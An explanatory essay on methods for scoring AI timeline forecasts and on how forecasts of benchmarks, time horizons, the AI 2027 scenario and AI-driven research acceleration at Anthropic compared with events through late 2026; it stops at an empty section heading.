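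The simplest way to grade forecasts is to count the hits. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. Neither figure accounts for how confident the forecasters were or how hard the predictions were, so someone who predicted only things that were almost certain to happen would score higher on both.

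Scoring rules grade the stated probability instead. The two most common are:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

log loss = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Here *p* is the probability given to the event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 0%.

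Suppose one model gives 50% to an event and another gives it 4%.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Log loss if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 4% | 0.92 | 3.22 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

If the event happens, the models' log losses differ by 2.53, the natural logarithm of 12.5, which is the ratio of 50% to 4%. A reader can multiply their earlier odds in favor of the 50% model by 12.5 to get their new odds. Someone who had thought the 4% model four times as likely to be right should now favor the 50% model by about three to one. The 4% model may still be sound, since events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25.

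The Brier score and log loss differ most on extreme forecasts, because the Brier score can't exceed 1 and log loss has no upper limit. A model whose only curve levels off below the milestone gives it a probability of zero, so its log loss becomes infinite if the milestone arrives.

Scoring rules work best with many outcomes. Nguyen and Fithian had thousands of attempts to score, by 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and used 12 scoring rules to compare ways of estimating time horizons. They split METR's data into five parts, fitted each method to four and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this for each part. A version in which all AI systems share one slope beat METR's original method on 11 of the 12 rules. But the fitting doesn't use the AI systems' release dates, so these scores can't help anyone choose between growth curves.

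### Scoring a whole range of dates

A timeline model produces a distribution over dates, not a single probability. A forecaster can turn that distribution into yes-or-no questions, one for each deadline, and score them all. In this invented example, the milestone arrives during 2029.

| Deadline | Model A: chance by then | Brier score | Model B: chance by then | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
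| End of 2027 | 20% | 0.04 | 4% | 0.002 |
| End of 2028 | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |
| End of 2029 | 70% | 0.09 | 25% | 0.56 |
| End of 2030 | 80% | 0.04 | 45% | 0.30 |
| Total | | 0.42 | | 0.88 |

Replacing the yearly deadlines with a continuous range gives the continuous ranked probability score:

score = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *o*(*t*))² d*t*

*F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by date *t*, and *o*(*t*) is 0 before it arrives and 1 afterwards. The result is in years. If a forecast names a single date with certainty, the result equals the number of years by which that date is wrong.

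Log loss uses only the probability that each model gave to the year in which the milestone arrived. Model A gave 20% to 2029 and Model B gave 15%, so their losses are 1.61 and 1.90. Model A wins by much less here, because log loss doesn't measure how close the rest of the distribution was to the right year.

Forecasters can also score forecasts of a milestone that hasn't arrived, because its absence is an outcome too. Model A gave a 50% chance that the milestone would not arrive by the end of 2028, and Model B gave 90%. When that date passes without the milestone, their log losses are 0.69 and 0.11, and Model B also has the better Brier score. A year later, Model A leads on both measures.

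Until a milestone arrives, each passing year favors later forecasts, and a forecast of "never" looks correct. Grading only the events that have already happened creates the opposite bias, because it leaves out every early forecast that did not come true. The forecaster can avoid both biases by choosing the deadlines in advance and scoring the forecasts as each one passes.

### Comparing the pace of events with a scenario

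Some forecasts come as a story with dates. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method for testing these:

1. Write a detailed scenario with concrete dates.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following it and, if so, estimate how fast they are moving along it.
4. Move the remaining dates earlier or later to match.

Suppose a scenario has a company's revenue growing from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, and real revenue reaches only $20 billion. If the scenario's growth is exponential, its revenue passes $20 billion after six months. Reality needed 12, so its pace is 0.5. The rescaled date is:

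new date = start + (time to the milestone in the scenario / pace)

A milestone 30 months into the scenario moves to 60 months. If the scenario's revenue rises in a straight line instead, it passes $20 billion after four months. The real pace is then one third of the scenario's, and the milestone moves to 90 months. The scenario's curve therefore affects the new date as much as the real revenue does, so the scenario's author should publish the whole curve, not only its endpoint.

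The final figure also depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions that the AI Futures Project graded were about compute. The group averaged by category so that compute would not dominate, and put the overall pace at about 65%. Without the categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The scenario's takeoff to superintelligence ends 33 months after publication, so that end date would move to about mid-2029 at a pace of 65% and to about mid-2028 at 84%.

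Graders who work from general impressions can also differ. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and that autumn *Checking in on AI-2027* put reality about one month behind the forecast. At 65% of the forecast's pace, reality would have been about two months behind by then.

A wrong starting value also distorts the measured pace of progress. When it wrote the scenario, the AI Futures Project had not seen METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers down, and it set uplift for early 2025 too high. Its later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as that original figure, so uplift appeared to have hardly moved when measured against the scenario, although the group believed it had risen significantly.

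The method's largest assumption is that the pace will stay the same. The group adjusted for an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and staff, which moved its takeoff forecast from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It had no similar way to predict a speedup. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026, Kokotajlo interpreted METR's findings on Anthropic to mean that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

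### Checking the inputs one at a time

A model can give the right date because two of its errors cancel out. Suppose uplift is really 1.5x today, (uplift − 1) doubles every four months, and AC requires an uplift of 20x, so AC arrives in 21 months. A forecaster who believes that uplift is 2x and that the doubling time is five months also gets 21 months. The forecast will look like a success, but the same inputs would give the wrong date for another milestone.

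Testing each input separately exposes such errors sooner. The forecaster lists the inputs, finds an independent measurement of each, puts the measured values into the model, and runs it again, as John Crox did with Davidson's model. In the invented case, a good measurement of today's uplift would show one of the errors immediately. After a year, real uplift would be 5x and the forecaster's figure would be 6.3x.

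In 2025, Nathan Delisle did a similar audit of *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay that predicted AGI by 2027. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), he separately checked each driver of growth in the essay's calculations.

Companies keep secret some of the numbers needed to test a forecast. The AI Futures Project could not tell whether anyone had run a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Its best guess was that nobody had, with "extremely wide uncertainty". Algorithmic progress is even harder to check because researchers disagree on how to measure it. Kwa calls it one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines, along with how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate.

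A company's internal data can help test a forecast before its milestone arrives. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test scores, training data and staff interviews. METR's best guess was that progress there was twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, which would put AI's own contribution at about 1.8x.

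This gives a rough test of Kwa's model. With *α* at 0.21, AI speeds up research 1.8-fold only when it does about 94% of the work, but his mid-range inputs imply a share of about 60% in January 2027. If METR is right, either labor matters more than Kwa assumed or automation has gone further. But at the low end of METR's range, the required share is about 64%, close to the model's 60%. The range is too wide to reject the model, and outsiders can't narrow it because parts of METR's report are redacted.

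Some inputs cannot be checked at all before the milestone arrives, such as the compute requirement in Bio Anchors.

### Predictions that nobody can settle

All of these tests need agreement on what happened, and a forecast about a contest can be tested only if somebody continues to run the contest. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked when a chatbot contest would first award its silver medal. The median forecast among its five forecasters was July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in March 2025, so nobody learned whether the forecasts were accurate.

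Whether AC has been reached is hard to settle because the definition depends on what a company would prefer to lose, and no company will have to make that choice. Two companies with the same AI might answer differently, and an executive's answer could depend on who is asking. Long time horizons are also vague. METR considers whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could only do the whole job alone. It says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person.

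Forecasts that assume no slowdown are also harder to test. If companies slow down, these forecasts can't be scored, and people may disagree about whether a delay was deliberate or ordinary.

Even clear questions can break before their deadline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which 421 people forecast the coming year, and several of its questions ran into trouble:

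- One asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category from its safety framework, so the question had no answer.
- The score that settled a question about computer use changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after the analysis came out.
- The survey gave $4.7 billion as the current combined revenue of three AI companies, using a figure for OpenAI that was four months old. The right number was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the first figure and $19.2 billion from the second.

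METR has changed how it measures time horizons several times since forecasters began predicting them. The new tasks of January 2026 raised GPT-5's estimate by the equivalent of about two and a half months of progress, assuming horizons double every four months. The March correction to the fitting method cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which is a month or so of progress at the same rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) warns that growth rates on the old and new tasks can't be directly compared over the whole period, and Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again in November.

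A test can also become too easy before a forecast can be settled. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's suite, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few unsolved tasks left, METR could hardly tell whether a forecast of 20 hours or one of 60 was correct. METR also doesn't promise to measure every leading system. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a forecast about the longest measured horizon could fail because METR had not tested the strongest model.

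Forecasters can prevent some of these problems by naming the exact version of the test, the date to read the result, a fallback measure and a person to settle disputes.

### Forecasts that change before their deadline

In November 2026 Lifland moved his median for Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) from about 2030 to 2027. If SAR arrives in 2027, his new forecast will look good and his old one bad. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but keeping only the last version before the event makes forecasters look more accurate than they were. It is fairer to save each version with its date and score it for the period when it was current.

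Metaculus also sets a spot scoring time and scores the forecast in place at that moment. For the chatbot question, this was two days after the question opened, so later revisions could not improve the spot score.

Graders can change their standards too. The scorecard for *Situational Awareness* states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to reinterpret a miss.

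### Predictions that succeed or fail together

Several correct predictions are weaker evidence if one cause explains them all. Epoch AI analyzed a survey covering five benchmarks and notes that scores on them tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. A single advance, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, could raise all five scores.

If *n* predictions have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

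effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five predictions with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent predictions. Suppose each of the five outcomes was twice as likely under one model as under another. Together they would favor the first model by 32 to one if they were independent, but by closer to two to one if they all had the same cause. Someone who adds up the log losses treats the predictions as independent and will become far too confident.

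### Why a correct prediction may not separate two models

An interim prediction helps to choose between models only if their predictions differ by more than the measurement error. Exponential and superexponential curves can stay closer than that for years. For example, both might start at a 12-hour horizon, with the exponential curve doubling every four months, while the superexponential curve takes 4.6 months for its first doubling and 8% less time for each later one than for the one before.

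| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 hours | 42 hours |
| 16 | 192 hours | 180 hours |
| 24 | 770 hours | 1,070 hours |
| 32 | 3,100 hours | 10,300 hours |
| 40 | 12,300 hours | 237,000 hours |

The two curves stay within about 16% of each other for the first 20 months, while the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom. With an interval that wide, a measurement that matched one curve exactly would also fit the other. The gap reaches threefold only after about 31 months. By then the faster curve is nine months from 125 years of work, the AI Futures Project's median requirement for AC, and the slower curve is 26 months from it.

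Past data do not settle which curve is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the author's starting assumption. The milestone's arrival might not settle the question either. The 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 under a constant doubling time and July 2028 to March 2032 under steady acceleration, so an arrival in late 2031 would fit both.

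Two forecasters can also predict the same score on every benchmark but disagree about what the scores mean. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that someone may predict a late date because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of real ability, rather than because they expect scores to rise slowly.

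The April 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder has the same gap. Jurkovic requires a time horizon of a month and a half and Lifland requires ten years, but on the same growth curve both make identical interim predictions for the time horizon. Scoring those predictions therefore can't show which requirement is right. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as what a company's engineers still have to do themselves once its AI reaches a horizon of a month and a half.

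## How have the forecasts fared against what happened?

Automated Coder (AC) had not arrived by December 2026, but many shorter-term forecasts could be checked by then, including predictions of benchmark scores, time horizons and the pace of events in *AI 2027*. Forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021 were mostly too low. The dates in *AI 2027* were too early, but a later model from the same team predicted that AI would speed up AI research later than it did.

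### Benchmark contests and the 2022 tournament

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized a contest to predict AI scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model solved about 50%. Steinhardt held another contest for 2023, and the forecasts were again too low.

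Some of the contestants were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events, but their skill did not carry over to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* instead reports that experts did worse than the forecasters, so it is unclear from these contests which group is more accurate.

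The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of the questions have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
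| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to one. But the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all of them. With a correlation of 0.8 between the questions, the four results carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and the odds fall to between three and four to one.

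Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

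The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 0.32 million tons that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

### What the expert panel expected

In June 2025 the same institute began a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

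One of them is the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day.

An event that happens 14 years before a deadline is consistent with a 60% forecast, but it can show that the forecaster expected it much later. If the yearly chance is constant, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 implies only about a 7% chance by November 2026. The most optimistic quarter of the panel gave at least 81%, which implies about 13% on the same assumption.

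The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to *Introducing LEAP*, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate it by the end of 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated.

Whether a forecast counts as wrong can depend on the question's resolution criteria. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The question requires the AI to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so his proof probably doesn't meet the first condition. The question may therefore stay open for years, even though AI's role in the solution has already surprised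 most experts.

In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon reached by the time the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey had closed. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's average since 2019, but since 2023 the doubling time had been closer to four months.

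They expected even slower progress in the longer term. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the two answers imply more than two years per doubling, slower than any trend METR has measured. In 2026 the superforecasters' median date for the same milestone was 2028, earlier than the experts', although the superforecasters had been the more cautious group about AI in the 2022 tournament.

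One of the panel's headline results cannot be scored as first reported. The institute said experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose it gives the same answer as someone who is only guessing. The institute corrected the wording after critics, including titotal, pointed this out.

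### The pace of AI 2027

In its first grading, in February 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated a pace of about 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July that raised the figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Events probably sped up between February and August, but the figures for the two months are not directly comparable because the graders changed what they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. They left out the computing budget of the scenario's main Chinese company because they had too little data, and they began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal AI systems.

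The difference affects the forecast date for AC. In April the group calculated that a pace of 65% would bring AC in 2028. In August it calculated that a pace of 75% would bring AC in mid-2027 and 60% in early 2028.

The group concedes several misses:

- **China's AI push.** The scenario's section on mid-2026 has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power. The forecasters note that they are not China experts, but think they would have heard if this had happened.
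- **Security.** The fictional company can by then resist criminal hacking groups and insiders. The forecasters judge that Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against their own AI agents, though the picture may look better for the theft of model weights alone.
- **Public salience.** The largest error among the graded numbers concerned how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey that the group had chosen showed no movement.

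The group believes that AI has become much more prominent and wonders whether it picked a poor measure of salience. That may be true, but the prediction should still be recorded as a miss, because forecasters who replace a measure after a miss are also grading themselves more kindly.

The technical predictions did better, and the "Coding Automation" section on early 2026 matched events closely. The scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind the leading American company, while the ECI suggests a gap of about four months. The group suspects the true gap is larger, because a four-month gap would have meant that China already had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

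The scenario's authors are grading their own work, which is a reason for caution. Still, they published the misses along with the hits.

### How the forecasters' own dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their median dates for AC twice since the release of the AI Futures Model in December 2025.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
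| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in measured time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways to estimate what AC requires |

Lifland's starting point comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and is a few months earlier than the mid-2032 date he gave when the model came out.

Most of the April revision came from data. METR had measured Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and their time horizons continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had also reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release.

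Judgment played a part too. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he requires for AC from three years of work to one. A rough calculation separates the two effects. Starting from 1.5 hours, three years of work is 12 doublings away, and one year is 10.4:

- at 5.5 months per doubling, 12 doublings take 66 months;
- at 4 months, they take 48, a saving of 18 months;
- with the lower requirement, the wait falls by about six more.

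The faster doubling time accounts for about three quarters of this reduction. Both effects are smaller in Kokotajlo's model because its later doublings speed up, and his date actually moved by about a year and a half. Lifland's date moved just as far, and the AI Futures Project lists no change to his requirement.

The doubling time changed partly because of new data, but also because METR switched to a new set of tasks and the forecasters re-examined existing measurements. A forecaster who had kept the old tasks would have changed their forecast less in response to the same events.

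The August revision came mostly from changes to the model. The group added uplift and revenue as ways to estimate what AC requires and began to assume no slowdown in all its dates. One correction to the code had the opposite effect and moved AC later, because the old code had made it arrive too soon. The group said that its timelines had hardly changed and that it was mainly more confident in them.

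Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, then about a year and a half earlier by April 2026. The release of Opus 4.6 in February, weeks after the January forecast, showed that the later date was not a sign of AI slowing down. In November the group again moved its dates for the automation of AI research much earlier, mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic.

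### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report had forecast transformative AI too late. On January 14, 2026, she predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on its software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

She extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up.

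Opus 4.6 then measured about 12 hours. On March 5 Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. For her median to be right, the next doubling would have to take ten months, longer than the average since 2019. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, which implies a doubling every 3.3 months.

Besides the 12-hour estimate, she relied on evidence that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had moved a large game to a new platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months. She thought agents might already have horizons above 100 hours on such precisely specified tasks.

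The most recent precise figure is the 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May. Earlier systems had 50% horizons four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, which would put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 12 to 19 hours. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was almost 11, which would put it at 34 hours. Benjamin Todd's estimate for the strongest models now available, converted from Anthropic's index, is 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, Cotra's January median was too low, though the outcome fell within her range, and her March correction was too high.

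METR may never be able to say which forecast was better, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite that Cotra was forecasting. The 20th percentile of her January forecast was 15 hours, so nearly four fifths of that distribution lies above 16 hours, as does all of her March revision.

Cotra also doubts that hours will remain a useful scale. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long software project is usually a collection of smaller tasks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others and keep a project of any size moving. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because breaking a six-month project into clean pieces might itself take two months. A colleague suggested measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would need.

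### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest departure from the AI Futures Model's forecasts in 2026 appeared in Anthropic's internal data. METR staff examined the data from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that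 the public one understated the acceleration.

The main measurement is the 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall, partly from evidence it could not publish, that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, and that it cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

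Staff gave a far higher estimate of the help they get. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff estimated a 12-fold speedup in informal polls, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR found no shortage of compute, data or new ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

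#### Why the result surprised forecasters

On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, so Lifland and colleagues read the assessment as showing that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

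Speeding up overall progress by 1.7x requires much more than a 1.7x uplift for workers. With Thomas Kwa's mid-range inputs, AI would have to multiply labor by about 12.5 to achieve that speedup. That is close to the staff's figure of 12, but a weak estimate's agreement with a rough model doesn't confirm either.

METR's assessment is strong evidence that the August model was too slow only if the true speedup is near METR's best guess. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, and AI causes 80% of the speedup, AI's contribution is about 1.23x, which is inside Greenblatt's range.

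#### Objections and replies

The most serious difficulty is that outsiders can't check the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information and used that right heavily. According to Infobae, METR admits that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some internal disagreements about the evidence.

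Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would be commercially damaging and would help other companies go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

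Skeptics had offered another explanation for Anthropic's progress before METR's assessment came out. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Claude Mythos Preview, the model at which scores jumped, took about 10^27 FLOP to train. That much compute would fit the industry's long-run trend but might be above Anthropic's own, since leaked information described a new class of models larger than Opus. If size caused the jump, progress should slow again once Anthropic's compute returns to trend.

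METR has better evidence on this point because it saw the compute figures, which the skeptics had to guess. Anthropic also finished training three more unreleased models between July and October. METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher when it includes the newest internal data, which is hard to explain with a single jump in the spring. But outsiders can't test those models.

The same analysis suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily toward the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make its own index higher than Epoch AI's. Constant inflation would raise every score without changing the growth rate, but inflation that grew after October 2025 would look like acceleration.

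METR's cautions about easily checked tasks and a slow baseline are also reasons to think its estimate is too high. The estimate could instead be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

The 80% estimate is the weakest number in the assessment. METR could compare Anthropic's progress before and after its researchers began to rely on AI, but not with the progress they would have made in 2026 without AI. Better evidence of a speedup would not by itself show that AI caused it.

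### Do the errors lean one way?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but someone who read their "in six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

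In March 2025 Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the models would keep driving progress through 2028. All four have done so so far, but he made the common mistake of underestimating how capable models would be by the end of 2026.

Another scorecard gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Five had come due by September 2026, and only one had come true, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too early. They predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

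The two scorecards conflict mainly because they cover different forecasts and use different grading rules. Bold predictions get more attention, so a list of prominent predictions will include many that were too early. The Ledger also counts a prediction as missed if the event comes a year late, while Todd would call the same forecaster slightly optimistic. Five settled predictions are too few to establish a rate.

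Forecast errors also depend on the kind of question. Forecasts have mostly been too low on benchmarks, which computers can score and developers can train for. They have more often been too high on what AI will change in the world, as with predictions about radiologists or the government takeover of Chinese AI in *AI 2027*. The date of AC falls between these two kinds of question, because AC requires AI to do a company's actual coding.

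Published retrospectives are not a fair sample of forecasts. People are more likely to write one after a striking miss, as Cotra did, and readers are more likely to share it. Retrospectives also overrepresent forecasts that underestimated progress, because a forecast that was too optimistic about 2040 can't fail until 2040. For example, the panel's forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem could by now have proved too cautious, but not too optimistic.

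Questions with a fixed date avoid that bias because the result can fall on either side of the forecast. Steinhardt's contestants forecast a score for June 2022, and the actual score was far higher. The forecasts for 2023 were also too low. So forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores, even if the published stories, taken together, make this look more common than it is.

Correcting for past misses is still harder than it looks. Most of these forecasts concern the same few years and the same improvement in language models, so dozens of misses may amount to two or three independent ones. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later after progress in 2025 fell behind their scenario, and the next few months showed that the new dates were too late.

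Few of the longer-term forecasts have resolved so far. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate on the resolved questions held no consistent view as a group about long-term risks, so short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

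## Should one choose a single model or combine several?

A few years of track record are not enough to tell which timeline model is right, but anyone planning around AI needs one set of probabilities. A forecaster can adopt the model they trust most, average several models with fixed weights, or average them and update the weights as events unfold.

Using a single model keeps the reasoning easy to follow, because every change in the forecast date comes from a change in an input or an equation. But it also gives every other model zero weight, and few people are confident enough in one model to do that.

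### Averaging with fixed weights

Models can be averaged only if they predict the same milestone, and the average should be of their probabilities for each deadline, not their dates. If one model's forecast centers on 2028 and another's on 2060, the average date is 2044, which is unlikely under both models. Averaging the probabilities keeps the peaks around 2028 and 2060.

Two common ways to average probabilities can give quite different answers. Suppose two models give an event 50% and 4%. The plain average is 27%. The other method takes the geometric mean of the odds, so 1 to 1 and 1 to 24 combine to about 1 to 4.9, or 17%. This method gives extreme forecasts more influence, and a single model that puts the probability at zero makes the combined figure zero. Some timeline models can produce a zero because they use curves that level off below the milestone, so the plain average is safer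 for them. Epoch AI used the plain average for the models in its 2023 review and the geometric mean of odds for the judgment-based forecasts.

The combined forecast also depends on how much weight each model gets. One Epoch AI staff member gave Bio Anchors a weight of 0.42 and Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, a forecast from historical base rates, 0.50. Another gave them 0.83 and 0.08. Applied to the probabilities in the review, the first set of weights gives a 26% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median arrival date after 2100, while the second gives a 41% chance and a median before 2100.

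### Reweighting by results

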